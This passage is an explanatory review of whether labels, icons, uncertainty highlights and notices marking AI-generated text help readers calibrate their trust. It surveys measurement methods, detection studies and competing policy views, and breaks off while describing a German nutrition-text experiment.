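# Do labels, icons and text markings for AI-generated writing calibrate readers' trust?

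## What the cues are and how calibrated trust is measured

Websites, chatbots and social platforms increasingly tell readers when AI has written a text, using labels such as "AI-generated", small icons, coloured highlights inside an answer, and standing notices that an assistant can make mistakes. An origin cue is any visible sign that an AI system produced all or part of a text. The EU, China and California now have laws on marking AI-generated content (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, *Drowning in AI Slop*, 2026). The relevant article of the EU's AI Act took effect on 2 August 2026. According to Smashing Magazine's *New EU Guidelines For AI Labelling* (2026), the EU duty covers only text on matters of public interest that was written entirely by AI and has not been reviewed or edited by a human.

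One hope is that these cues will help readers judge how much to trust a text by telling them where it came from. Trust is calibrated when it rises and falls with the text's accuracy. The term goes back to a model by Lee and See, which Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025) apply to chatbots in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*. In that model, people overtrust a system when they rely on it beyond its abilities, and undertrust it when they ignore good help. Readers who overtrust a text accept its errors, while those who undertrust it reject sound information.

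A cue can therefore lower trust without calibrating it. If readers trust every labelled text less by the same amount, they become warier but no better at telling a sound text from a faulty one. An experimenter needs measures that distinguish better calibration from lower trust, and it also helps to know what a perfectly rational reader could have learned from the cue.

### Labels, icons, highlights and notices

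Labels come in two kinds that are easy to confuse. Process labels describe how content was made ("AI-generated"), while harm labels warn that content is false or may mislead. Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, compared the two in survey experiments with images, run in October and December 2023. One of their process labels described a post as containing "media that was generated using artificial intelligence". Their "False" label referred to a review by independent fact-checkers, and a harm label in the second experiment warned that the image "could mislead people". Some wordings mix the two kinds. "Manipulated" literally describes a process, but most people would read it as an accusation.

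The two kinds of label also have different standards of success. A harm label is supposed to reduce belief. A process label goes on accurate and misleading content alike, so a platform might want it to inform readers without otherwise changing their behaviour, as Wittenberg and colleagues point out. A drop in belief may therefore be an unwanted side effect of a process label.

Platforms word their labels differently. *More Human or More AI?* (2026), a study of disclosure in journalism, lists "AI Info" at Meta, "AI-generated" and "creator labeled as AI-generated" at TikTok, and "Altered or synthetic content" at YouTube. For text, researchers have tried "Content Generated by AI" and a Dutch phrase meaning "Written by artificial intelligence". The business software company SAP tells its designers to label text fields that hold AI-written text "Created with AI", and to leave the label off when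 AI played no part. Most of these labels indicate only whether AI was used. *The Reported Engagement with AI Level (REAL) Rating* (2026) instead proposes a set of marks for different levels of AI involvement, which authors would put on title pages, in headers or in email footers.

The usual icon is the sparkle, one or more small four-pointed stars. ServiceNow's *Identifying AI content*, a guide for designers of business software, uses the same purple sparkles for opt-in indicators, which invite the user to start an AI feature, and output indicators, which mark what the AI produced. Cloudscape, Amazon's design system, is stricter about labels. Designers may put the sparkle only on labels for generative AI output, and should label a list of such outputs once, at the top, to avoid overwhelming users.

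It is less clear whether readers take the sparkle as a sign of AI. One participant in the user research for Google Design's *All That Sparkles Is AI* recognised an AI feature at once from "the star on top". But Kate Kaplan of the consultancy Nielsen Norman Group found "widely and wildly varied interpretations", as quoted in The Digital Insider's *The Proliferation and Problem of the ✨ Sparkles ✨ Icon*.

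A doubt mark is a highlight, score or phrase that shows which parts of an AI answer may be wrong. Chatbots run on large language models, which write text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and assign a probability to each candidate token. Designers can use these probabilities to colour the text. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025) highlighted a token in strong red when its log probability fell below −1 (a probability of about 37%) and in pale pink when it fell below −0.5 (about 61%).

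Marks can also cover units larger than a word. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) built three displays of uncertainty for answers to medical questions. The first shaded the background of each word red, with darker shades for greater uncertainty. The second split the answer into a central claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own score. The third showed a single bar for the whole answer. The scores for arguments and whole answers came from asking the model how sure it was, which tends to produce overconfident scores. A low token probability is also an imperfect sign of error, since a model may split probability between two equally correct words.

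The crudest cue is a standing notice, such as a warning that the system can make mistakes. Villavicencio and colleagues describe these warnings as ubiquitous on the major chatbot platforms. Bo and colleagues tested a version that began "Remember to verify this information" and put it under every answer, right or wrong.

The AI Act requires makers of generative systems to mark their output with machine-readable signals, such as invisible watermarks or metadata. These signals become cues for readers only when a platform detects them and adds a visible label.

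### Trust, belief, persuasion, sharing and reliance

Studies of these cues often report an effect on "trust" when they measured something narrower. Five outcomes need to be distinguished, because a label can change one without changing the others.

Trust itself is an attitude towards a source. Ryser and colleagues quote two classic accounts of it, the sociologist Niklas Luhmann's, in which trust is a way of reducing uncertainty when information is incomplete, and Rousseau and colleagues', in which it is a willingness to be vulnerable to someone from whom one expects goodwill. Experimenters measure trust with questionnaires, for instance by asking how far participants agree that a chatbot's advice seems accurate. A single rating can miss how trust varies with the need for accuracy. In a survey that Ryser and colleagues ran from December 2024 to January 2025, one respondent put their trust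 in ChatGPT at 100% "if it's ok to be wrong" and at 70 to 80% when the answer had to be correct.

Belief is about a particular claim. Wittenberg and colleagues showed respondents a post, gave them a distractor task to draw their attention away from the post and its label, and then asked them to rate on a five-point scale how far they believed the post's core claim and, in the second experiment, how credible they found the image.

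Persuasion is a change in a reader's opinion on the issue a text argues about. Experimenters usually ask for readers' opinions before and after reading, or compare them with those of a group that read something else. A reader may doubt a statistic in an essay on rent control and still come to view rent control more favourably. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) therefore treats perceived accuracy as one outcome and looks separately for spillover effects.

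Most experiments measure intended rather than actual sharing, by asking participants how likely they would be to share, like or comment on a post. People share things because they are funny or personally relevant, so sharing may not fall as much as belief does. Wittenberg and colleagues asked about engagement before belief, which kept the belief question from influencing answers about sharing.

Reliance means acting on an AI answer, as distinct from professing trust in it. Bo and colleagues measured it in two stages, with 400 participants and advice from GPT-4o, the leading model when they ran the experiment. Participants first answered a question alone. They then saw the AI's advice and answered again. On multiple-choice questions, switching to the AI's answer counted as reliance. On numerical questions (how many chickpeas are in this jar?) the measure was the weight of advice:

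weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (AI's estimate − first estimate)

Someone who first guesses 300, gets a suggestion of 400 from the AI and settles on 350 has given the advice a weight of 0.5. A weight of zero means the person ignored the advice, and one means they adopted it fully. The measured rate of reliance depends heavily on the cut-off. When Bo and colleagues counted any weight above 0.01 as reliance, participants relied on the AI in 79.7% of trials. With a cut-off of 0.99, the figure from the same data was 32.7%.

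Following wrong advice is over-reliance, and rejecting right advice is under-reliance. Bo and colleagues combine the two in an appropriate reliance ratio, which is the rate at which people follow advice that would help them divided by the rate at which they follow advice that would not. They leave out cases where a person's first answer agreed with the AI, since that person had no decision to make. A ratio of 1 means that people follow good and bad advice equally often. A notice that lowers the first rate from 70% to 60% and the second from 35% to 30% reduces over-reliance but leaves the ratio at 2.

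Behavioural measures can also include whether readers check the AI's answer. In the medical study by Villavicencio and colleagues, 192 participants each answered eight questions while seeing an AI answer, which was correct for four questions and wrong for the other four. The researchers recorded whether participants agreed with the AI, how confident they were in their own answers, and whether they opened the links provided or searched the web. Participants could agree with the AI with or without checking, and only unchecked agreement is a concern.

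### Discernment

The main measure of belief is discernment, the average rating of true items minus the average rating of false items. For example, if readers rate unlabeled true items 3.8 on average and unlabeled false items 2.2, on a scale from 1 (certainly false) to 5 (certainly true), discernment is 1.6.

| | True items | False items | Discernment | Average of all items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
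| No label | 3.8 | 2.2 | 1.6 | 3.0 |
| Uniform penalty | 3.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 2.7 |
| Calibrating label | 3.8 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.8 |
| Compressing label | 3.6 | 2.6 | 1.0 | 3.1 |

*Invented figures, with equal numbers of true and false items.*

Under a uniform penalty, readers rate every item 0.3 lower, so the gap between true and false items does not change. A calibrating label lowers the ratings of false items only. A compressing label brings the ratings of true and false items closer together, as might happen if readers gave more weight to the label and less to the content.

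The last column shows how easily a study can miss the difference. An experimenter who reports only the average over all items finds a drop of 0.3 for the uniform penalty and 0.2 for the calibrating label, and would probably conclude that both labels reduce trust. An experimenter who tests only false items finds drops of 0.3 and 0.4 and might call both labels a success. Measuring discernment requires both accurate and misleading items. Wittenberg and colleagues used only misleading images, so their experiments could show that labels lower belief in falsehoods but not what the same labels would do to belief in accurate content.

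Discernment can drop partly because of the limits of the rating scale. If readers already rate false items near 1, those ratings have little room to fall, so a general increase in suspicion lowers the ratings of true items more and narrows the gap. The gap also doesn't show whether ratings of true or false items changed. A label that raised true items to 4.2 and left false ones at 2.2 would produce the same gap of 2.0 as the calibrating label, with very different consequences for honest publishers. *The Misinformation Susceptibility Test (MIST)* therefore scores the detection of real news and of fake news separately, alongside overall discernment, and adds measures of general distrust and general naivety.

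Readers already tell true news from false fairly well. *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, a meta-analysis covering 194,438 participants in 40 countries, found that people rated true news as more accurate than fact-checked false news by 1.12 standard deviations, which is a large effect. They also leaned towards scepticism, as they were somewhat better at rating false news as inaccurate than at rating true news as accurate, a smaller effect of 0.32. If this also holds for AI-written text, a uniform penalty makes readers who already lean towards scepticism more sceptical.

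### Sensitivity and response bias

Signal detection theory makes the same distinction for yes-or-no judgements. It separates sensitivity (written d′, "d-prime"), the ability to tell true items from false ones, from response bias (written c), a general readiness to answer "true" or "false" whatever the item. Let H be the share of true items that readers call true and F the share of false items that they call true. The function z converts a share into a distance from the centre of a bell curve, in standard deviations. Then

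d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

In *Misinformation effects in an online sample*, a negative c indicates a bias towards "true" and a positive c indicates a bias towards "false".

We can convert the ratings in the earlier example into true-or-false judgments. We assume that readers' impressions of a text's truth, on the 1-to-5 scale, vary around the averages in the table with a standard deviation of one point, and that readers call a text true when their impression exceeds 3.

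| | True items called true | False items called true | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No label | 79% | 21% | 1.6 | 0.0 |
| Uniform penalty | 69% | 14% | 1.6 | 0.3 |
| Calibrating label | 79% | 12% | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| Compressing label | 73% | 34% | 1.0 | −0.1 |

With this scatter, d′ equals discernment, and the uniform penalty of 0.3 appears as a response bias of 0.3. Under the uniform penalty, readers accept about eight fewer of every 100 false texts and reject about ten more of every 100 true ones. With the calibrating label, they reject slightly more of the false texts without rejecting more of the true ones.

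This problem has misled misinformation researchers before. Early evaluations were encouraging for Bad News, an online game that teaches players the tricks of fake news by having them produce it. *Re-examining the bad news game* describes how Modirrousta-Galian and Higham reanalysed the available experiments with signal detection methods. In all but two cases, they found that players had become more inclined to call headlines false without getting better at telling which ones were. In a sample of more than 14,000 players where the ability to tell true headlines from false did improve, it rose by 0.17 standard deviations, while the tendency to call headlines false rose by 0.40.

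Response bias is also worth measuring, though. *Cognitive load and individual differences as drivers of health-related misinformation* reports that sensitivity and response bias both predict how readily people accept false health claims. More suspicious readers believe fewer falsehoods. Whether the extra suspicion is worthwhile depends on how many of the texts they read are false and how much harm it does to disbelieve a true one.

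### When a label carries information about accuracy

How far *should* a reader's trust move on seeing a label? Bayes' rule gives the answer in terms of odds:

posterior odds of falsity = prior odds of falsity × P(label | false) / P(label | true)

The prior odds are the odds that a post is false before the reader looks for a label. P(label | false) is the share of false posts that carry a label, and P(label | true) is the share of true posts that do. The ratio of the first share to the second determines how much seeing a label should change the reader's odds that the post is false.

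If 200 of 1,000 posts are false, the prior odds that a post is false are 1 to 4. If labels appear on 60% of the false posts and 30% of the true ones, the ratio of these rates is 2, so the odds for a labelled post rise to 1 to 2. Labels then appear on 120 false and 240 true posts, so 33% of labelled posts are false. Of the 640 posts without a label, 80 are false, or 12.5%, compared with 20% of all posts.

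In this invented feed the label is informative, so a well-calibrated reader would trust labelled posts somewhat less and unlabelled posts somewhat more. Some implied authenticity, meaning extra credibility for items without a label when others have one, would be reasonable. But two out of three labelled posts are still true, so a reader who takes "AI-generated" to mean "false" will be wrong about most of them.

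If labels fall on true and false posts at the same rate, the ratio is 1 and a label should not change how likely a reader thinks a post is to be false. With 30% of each group labelled, 60 of the 300 labelled posts are false, which is 20%, the same rate as in the whole feed. A standing notice is the extreme case because it accompanies every answer. It can remind users that errors happen, but it cannot help them tell which answers are wrong. A competent harm label has a much higher ratio. If fact-checkers flag 60% of false posts and 1% of true ones, the ratio is 60, and about 94% of flagged posts are false.

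The ratio for a process label depends on who uses AI and for what, not on any built-in connection with truth, so it will change over time. As careful publishers increasingly draft with AI and disclose it, P(label | true) rises and the label becomes weaker evidence of falsity, even if its wording stays the same.

When platforms label only some AI-generated content, a missing label becomes less informative. The best recent figures concern images and video. Rijsbosch and colleagues audited Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube in 2026 and found platform labels on only 33% of the deepfakes that experts had identified in posts on sensitive topics. When the researchers uploaded AI-generated test content with standard provenance signals still in it, the platforms labelled 61% of the uploads. We can't infer a labelling rate for text from these figures, but the same arithmetic applies. Suppose that AI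 wrote 60% of the false posts and 30% of the true ones in the feed above, and that the platform labels half of the AI-written posts in each group. The ratio is still 2, and a labelled post still has a 33% chance of being false. But an unlabelled post now has a 17% chance of being false, close to the overall 20%.

Evasion does more damage, because people who set out to deceive have a reason to remove the signals that lead to a label. If the platform catches only a quarter of the false AI-written posts and half of the true ones, labels end up on 15% of all false posts and 15% of all true posts, so the ratio falls to 1. The label then no longer helps readers tell whether a post is false, even though AI-written posts in this feed are still false more often than the rest.

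### How much models differ in guessing

The calculation so far uses one error rate for all AI-written text, but the rate depends heavily on which model wrote the text. Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, reports a "hallucination rate" in its test of factual recall, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. This is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers, partial answers and refusals. It measures how often a model guesses when it does not know the answer, not the share of all its answers that are wrong, so a model that knows little can still score well if it declines to answer when it does not know.

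The rate varies widely between models. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports October 2026 rates of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put the newer GPT-6.2 Astra at 59% and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol at 55%. The rate also varies with the effort setting. Artificial Analysis lists Gemini 4 Carbon at 11% at high effort and 4% at medium effort.

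Readers care more about the chance that an answer they see is wrong. This can be estimated from the published scores, because the firm's net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort got 58% of the questions right and an estimated 5% wrong, so roughly 7 in 100 of the answers it gave were false. Claude Opus 5.5, with a net score of 48 and a guessing rate of 50%, got about 65% right and 17% wrong, or 21 false answers in every 100 it gave (leaving partial answers aside). Claude Opus 5.5 answered more questions correctly, but its answers were about three times as likely to be wrong.

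These questions are deliberately hard, and error rates on everyday ones will be lower. An editor may also have reviewed a published article, which tests of a model alone can't account for. Still, the label "AI-generated" would be equally true of an answer from any of these models. Knowing which model wrote the answer, and whether anyone checked it, would help readers considerably more in deciding whether to believe it.

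## Four views of what the cues achieve

An "AI-generated" label is a poor guide to accuracy when models differ this much, but indicating accuracy is only one reason to use it. Regulators and platforms argue that origin cues inform readers and protect them from deception. Some critics think the cues penalise AI text whether or not it is true. Others think the cues don't make its arguments less persuasive, or that interfaces should mark doubtful content rather than AI content. Experiments can settle the part of this dispute that concerns how readers behave, but not the part about what disclosure is for.

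### Origin cues inform and protect

The case for disclosure starts from the finding that most readers can't recognise AI writing unaided. The best-known evidence, which predates ChatGPT, comes from *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed* (Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman, 2022). In six experiments, 4,600 people judged whether AI had written profiles for job, dating and home-sharing sites. Participants in the three main experiments were right 50 to 52% of the time, about the same as guessing. Paying them for correct answers or giving them immediate feedback made almost no difference.

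Participants agreed with one another more often than chance would explain, which suggests that they shared rules of thumb. Most of these rules were wrong. Participants tended to associate grammatical mistakes with AI, although profiles with mistakes were 15% less likely to be AI-generated. They associated talk of family with human authors, although it was equally common in AI and human profiles. Repetition and nonsense were more common in AI profiles, and a simple rule based on those two features would have been right 58.8% of the time. A deceiver can exploit readers' mistaken rules. When the researchers selected AI profiles that fitted readers' idea of human writing, participants judged 65.7% of them to be human, compared with 51.7% of the profiles that people had written.

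AI systems now write better and readers have seen far more of their output, so detection accuracy could have risen or fallen. Ramos (2026), in *Is it Cake or is it AI?*, reviewed 30 studies published in 2025 and 2026. Of 24 estimates for text, only two were clearly above chance. In one, Hungarian readers correctly judged whether narratives were written by a human or an AI 66% of the time. In the other, people who knew in advance that their chat partner might be an AI were right 85% of the time, compared with 52% for people in the same study who weren't warned. The difference is encouraging for supporters of disclosure, but the study had only 21 participants. An earlier experiment by Köbis and Mossink, summarised in *Intellectual Humility as a Cognitive Filter for AI-Generated Health Misinformation* (2026), found that warnings about possible AI authorship reduced trust overall without significantly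 improving detection.

The count of two in 24 somewhat understates readers' ability. Ramos based the margins of error on the number of readers, not the number of judgements, so a study with few readers could hardly count as clearly above chance. Two people who rated applications to a physical therapy programme identified AI-written personal statements with 97% and 99% accuracy, but their result doesn't count.

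Some readers are very good at telling AI writing from human writing. For *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust* (2025), Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer hired nine people in the months up to January 2025 to judge whether nonfiction articles came from a person or an AI. The four who rarely or never used AI for writing flagged 57% of the AI articles and about 52% of the human ones, which is close to guessing. The five who often wrote with AI caught 93% of the AI articles and wrongly flagged about 4% of the human ones. The majority vote of these five was wrong on one of 300 articles. But the researchers had recruited most of the five for their resemblance to an early top scorer, so the results don't show how well frequent users typically do. Their accuracy could also drop when the model changed. One of them caught 87% of the articles by GPT-4o but only 17%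 of those by o1-pro, a model that OpenAI released during the study.

Training helps somewhat. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025), Milička, Marklová and colleagues showed 254 Czech speakers pairs of short passages in February and March 2025, one written by a person and one by GPT-4o. Participants who were told the right answer after each pair chose correctly 65.1% of the time, compared with 55.4% for those who weren't. The group without feedback did worst when most confident, choosing correctly less than half the time at the top of the confidence scale. Even with feedback, participants were wrong about a third of the time, although they knew that one of the two passages was AI-written.

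Readers also struggle to identify AI writing in longer texts. In the first half of 2026, Ferstler, Podoxin and colleagues (2026), in *AI translation of literary texts is 'fine'*, gave 15 avid readers two English versions of roughly the first 30 pages of recent novels, one by a professional translator and one by a system built on current models. The readers correctly identified the AI version in 17 of 30 comparisons. Some relied on em dashes, or on the assumption that an AI wouldn't swear.

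Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026), in *Can Humans Tell?*, conclude from their experiment with news that platforms cannot leave detection to users, and recommend verifiable records of where content came from. The experiment is weak support for this conclusion because about 98% of its news fragments were machine-written, leaving few human-written ones for comparison. The broader literature supports the conclusion better.

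Readers who can't recognize AI-generated writing depend on someone to tell them. *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?* (2026) says that they depend on writers for this, and adds that policymakers, publishers and moderators usually set the disclosure rules, rather than the people who write and read the text. Supporters of origin cues draw on this dependence to make two arguments that are easy to confuse.

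One view is that readers have a right to know how content was made, whatever effect this has on their beliefs. Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2023), in *Labeling AI-Generated Content*, a policy brief mainly about images, audio and video, suggest that telling people where content came from may have value in itself. They add that platforms may find it easier to establish how something was made than whether it is true, and that people who distrust fact-checkers may accept a neutral statement about process. Many platforms use similar language. Gao, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Governance of AI-Generated Content*, examined the published policies of 40 social media platforms between April and June 2025. Eighteen described disclosing or labelling AI content, and most of those with disclosure rules for users gave authenticity, transparency and trust as the reasons. DeviantArt, Medium and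 Pixiv, which host creative work, were more concerned with authorship. They want audiences to be able to tell human work from machine work, partly to protect human creators.

The other argument is that labels protect readers, because people who know a text came from AI are harder to deceive. The European Commission combines both arguments in *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026), saying that labelling requirements help people recognise AI content, "reducing the risk of deception and manipulation". But recognition reduces deception only if it changes what readers believe, and does so more for misleading text than for sound text.

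This is most plausible when readers are relying on who wrote the text. A restaurant review, for example, implies that the writer ate there. One study in Ramos's review found that 151 online consumers distinguished genuine restaurant reviews from AI-generated fakes with only 53% accuracy. A reliable label would have given them a good reason to discount the fakes. An explanation of tax law, by contrast, can be right or wrong whoever wrote it.

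Supporters can also point out that readers act on suspicions about authorship when there is no label. Readers in the translation study tended to prefer the version they believed was human, though they were often wrong about which one it was and may also have guessed "human" because they liked it. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) studies Amazon reviewers who accuse books of being AI-written, and leaves open whether they recognise AI text or misjudge human authors. With a reliable label, readers would at least suspect the right books.

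As an alternative to labels, Jakesch and colleagues proposed training AI systems to write in a recognisable style, an "AI accent", so that readers could again rely on intuition to tell AI writing from human writing. In Stanford HAI's *Was this written by a human or AI?* (2023), Hancock compared it to a regional accent, which listeners place without effort. An AI accent would survive copying and pasting, which a label usually doesn't, but anyone who wanted to deceive readers could remove it by asking another model to rewrite the text.

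### Origin cues penalise AI text, true or false

Critics can accept all the evidence on detection and draw the opposite conclusion from it. If readers see no difference between two texts until one is labelled, a lower rating for the labelled text reflects their attitude to AI rather than a fault they found in the writing.

Research on art gives the clearest examples. According to *Beauty Is Human* (2026), people rate identical paintings as less beautiful and less valuable when they are labeled as AI-generated. In one study, people did so while saying that they couldn't tell AI paintings from human ones. The usual explanations are that people value the effort behind a work, its connection to a maker, and the experience they attribute to a human mind. These are sensible reasons to prefer a human poem, but they have little bearing on whether a summary of a court ruling is correct.

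The relevant idea for factual text is algorithm aversion, which *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) defines as a tendency to resist relying on algorithms even when they demonstrably outperform human judgement. People are especially quick to abandon an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake. A reader who once caught a chatbot inventing a reference may therefore distrust the next labelled article, even if a different model wrote it and an editor checked every line. The aversion tends to be stronger for tasks that people regard as subjective, and among experts in the field.

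The penalty also comes from how readers interpret the label. Altay and Gilardi concluded from the headline experiments described in The Decoder's *People distrust headlines labeled as "AI-generated"* that many readers take "AI-generated" to mean that no human took part. Gao and colleagues found that only nine of the 40 platforms defined AI-generated content or related terms, and the definitions differed. Readers who assume full automation will often be right on Pixiv, whose definition covers only work in which AI did all or most of the production, but often wrong on TikTok, whose definition covers images, video and audio with any degree of AI involvement.

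The penalty also changes what writers do. *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?* (2026) models a platform whose viewers discount labelled content and which punishes creators it catches hiding their use of AI. Mandatory disclosure is the better policy only in a middle range, where AI content is valuable but not dominant and the cost savings are substantial but not overwhelming. When AI quality is high, the discount deters creators from using tools that would improve their work. The model assumes the discount, so it isn't evidence that one exists. The size of any such penalty matters to writers as well as readers, because writers who disclose their use of AI bear it, while those who hide it avoid it unless they are caught.

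Another line of research predicts that a label will *raise* trust. The machine heuristic is a mental shortcut by which people assume that machines perform better than humans. The reasoning is that a machine has no career or party to defend, so what it produces must be objective. *Machine heuristic* (2024) used three surveys with 1,129 participants to develop a seven-item scale of how strongly a person holds this belief. People associated machines with words such as "expert" and "fair", but also "rigid" and "superfluous". If this shortcut governed reactions to labels, readers would trust AI text more when it was labeled, and might well do so equally whether the text was true or false.

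Recent support for the heuristic is mixed. *AI Credibility Signals Outrank Institutions and Engagement in Shaping News Perception* (2025) compared how accuracy assessments from ChatGPT and from the news service Ground News affected people's judgments of headlines. Despite the paper's title, Ground News had the larger effect overall, but participants discounted its assessments when a headline went against their politics. ChatGPT's assessments raised accuracy ratings on both sides. But ChatGPT was assessing news it hadn't written, and readers may not trust news it writes as much as they trust its assessments.

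In *Normalizing AI*, Jung, Piercy and Spence (2026) showed 233 people a short post from either a human journalist or an AI news bot. Participants who believed strongly in the machine heuristic rated the posts as more credible, but the source made no significant difference in the sample as a whole. The researchers call this the "evanishing effect", in which people recognise the cue but it no longer changes their evaluations. One small experiment with a single short post can't establish that such cues are losing their effect. If they are, both the penalty and the bonus may be limited to the years when AI writing was new.

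Aversion and the machine heuristic can also both be right, but about different kinds of text. People resist algorithms for tasks they see as subjective and welcome their advice in some other areas, so the same label might raise trust in a currency report and lower it in an obituary. An average over many kinds of text could then show no effect because the two effects cancel out.

### Origin cues inform but leave persuasion intact

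Algorithm aversion and the machine heuristic both assume that readers judge a text by its source, but the source may matter much less when the text argues a case. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) offer this explanation for the null result of their July 2024 experiment in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*. They suggest that language models tend to argue from evidence and logic, whereas people more often use vivid images and personal stories, and that a logical, factual case is credible whoever makes it.

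The idea fits an old distinction between testimony and argument. Someone who says "I saw the accident" is asking to be trusted, and the statement loses its value if there was no witness. But if someone argues that a tax will raise rents because it discourages building, readers can examine the reasoning themselves. An "AI-generated" label therefore destroys the value of testimony but leaves an argument as strong as it was. On this view, readers who ignore the label on an argument are behaving reasonably.

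This also explains how a label could lower ratings without weakening persuasion. Gallegos and colleagues cite earlier work in which people's ratings of political messages did not necessarily match how much the messages persuaded them. The full title of *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* describes the same pattern, adding that labelling "has limited broader effects".

But arguments rest on facts, and readers can't check most facts by thinking about them. An invented statistic makes an argument look as well supported as a real one does. Gallegos and colleagues corrected any factual errors in their messages before showing them to participants, so ignoring the label did those readers no harm. With an unedited text from an error-prone model, a reader might follow the logic correctly and still reach a false conclusion.

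Gallegos and colleagues expect their finding to have limits. They think labels would probably reduce a message's persuasiveness more if models wrote in a personal, human-sounding way, although writers who must disclose their use of AI would have less reason to ask for that style. They do not oppose labels, which they think would probably improve transparency, but they think the effect on persuasion should not be the main reason for requiring them.

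### Interfaces should mark doubt, not origin

Readers deciding whether to believe a text want to know whether it is accurate, and its origin is at best an indirect clue. David Rand of MIT, who co-wrote both the 2023 policy brief and a study of label wording, points out in Eastwood's *How should AI-generated content be labeled?* that much AI-generated content is not misleading and much misleading content is not made with AI. Even a perfect system of process labels would mark an accurate machine-written weather report and leave unmarked a misleading rumour that somebody typed by hand. Altay and Gilardi likewise suggest marking harmful AI content explicitly instead of relying on the label "AI-generated" alone.

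The argument is even stronger for chatbots, because users already know that an AI wrote the answer. Labeling the answer as AI-generated gives them no new information, but marking uncertain sentences could show them which ones to check.

Some detection researchers take a similar view. *Intellectual Humility as a Cognitive Filter* argues that if recognising AI text does not affect how credible people find it, teaching them to recognise it may not be enough, and they will also need practice in evaluating content. Ramos questions whether the ability to distinguish AI writing from human writing should matter so much. Evaluators often rated AI-written application statements and manuscripts above human ones. Ramos concludes that admissions committees should value application statements for verifiable facts about a candidate and stop rewarding polish, which applicants with money could always buy.

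The main objection is that doubt is harder to establish than origin. Deciding what is false is difficult and contentious, which Wittenberg and colleagues list among the reasons one might prefer process labels. A doubt mark needs no human judge but relies on the model's own uncertainty, so it misses errors the model makes with full confidence. Readers may then trust those errors more because other passages are highlighted. Doubt marks also need an interface with access to the model. Once someone pastes a chatbot's answer into a post, the probabilities behind the highlights are lost, and only a note about origin is easy to keep with the text.

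### Which views can be true together

The right-to-know argument is compatible with every criticism above. Readers can be entitled to learn that AI wrote an essay even if the essay persuades them anyway, and even if the label makes them unfairly suspicious. But the argument depends on readers noticing the cue and understanding it. For example, if an editor rewrote half the text, a label that convinces readers no human took part misinforms them.

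The protective argument needs much more from the evidence, as the table sets out.

| Possible finding | Right to know | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| Readers miss or misread the cue | Not served | Fails |
| Readers understand the cue and believe the text as much as before | Served | Fails, unless behaviour changes in some other way |
| Belief falls equally for true and false text | Served, at a cost to honest writers | Readers accept fewer falsehoods and fewer truths |
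| Belief falls more for false text | Served | Succeeds |

A null effect on belief therefore defeats the argument that labels protect readers from deception, but not the argument that readers have a right to know. Advocates who rely on both should say which one justifies a particular rule, since the two could lead to different designs. A rule based on the right to know would require a neutral label on all AI text within its scope, even accurate text, while a rule meant to protect readers would require a conspicuous label on text likely to deceive.

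An interface can mark both doubt and origin. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026), a study of AI disclosure in social media feeds, treats process and harm labels as complementary. One participant objected to fake war images "regardless if it's labeled or not", an objection that no origin label could resolve. In practice, though, each added mark competes with the others for space and readers' attention.

The views contradict each other in what they predict. If labels improve readers' judgement, they don't lower trust in all labelled text by the same amount. A label also can't both lower and raise the average reader's belief in the same text.

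### The questions that divide the views

Six factual questions would settle most of the disagreement.

1. Do readers notice an origin cue and understand it? The right-to-know argument fails if they don't. The answer also affects how to read null results, since a label that participants never saw could not have changed their minds.

2. Do labels change what readers believe and what persuades them? Algorithm aversion predicts that belief will fall and the machine heuristic that it will rise. Gallegos and colleagues' account predicts that a well-argued text will persuade as many people with a label as without one.

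3. Do labels help readers tell true from false? The protective argument needs discernment to improve. Critics who expect a uniform penalty predict that it will stay where it was, and those who favour harm labels think that only a warning tied to accuracy can raise it.

4. What do labels do to text that carries none? Wittenberg and colleagues raise two opposite possibilities: implied authenticity, or a suspicion that spreads to everything. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* notes that labelling every piece of AI media isn't feasible, so some of it will always sit among the unlabelled items.

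5. Do labels change what people share and engage with? If they slow the spread of falsehoods without altering belief, part of the protective argument survives. If accurate posts lose just as much of their audience, honest writers have another reason to hide their use of AI.

6. Do marks inside the text help readers catch errors? The case for marking doubt depends on this. It would collapse if people ignored the highlights, or checked the highlighted words and accepted everything else.

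## Whether readers notice and understand the cue

Readers can easily miss a cue about who wrote a text. In *Perceptions of AI‐generated informational texts and effects of the source*, König, Podszun and colleagues (2026) put a plain one-sentence label under short health texts. Most people who received the label said afterwards that the text had not mentioned who wrote it.

### The nutrition-text experiment

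The researchers recruited 828 adults in Germany through a commercial panel, matched to the population on age, gender and education. On 30 September 2024, they used the free version of ChatGPT to generate three texts answering common questions about diets, supplements and snacks. A nutritional scientist on the team checked the texts for accuracy, and the team used them unedited. Each participant read one text of fewer than 200 words. Half of them also saw a sentence directly below it that read, "Note: This text was written by ChatGPT, an artificial intelligence." The other half saw no source.

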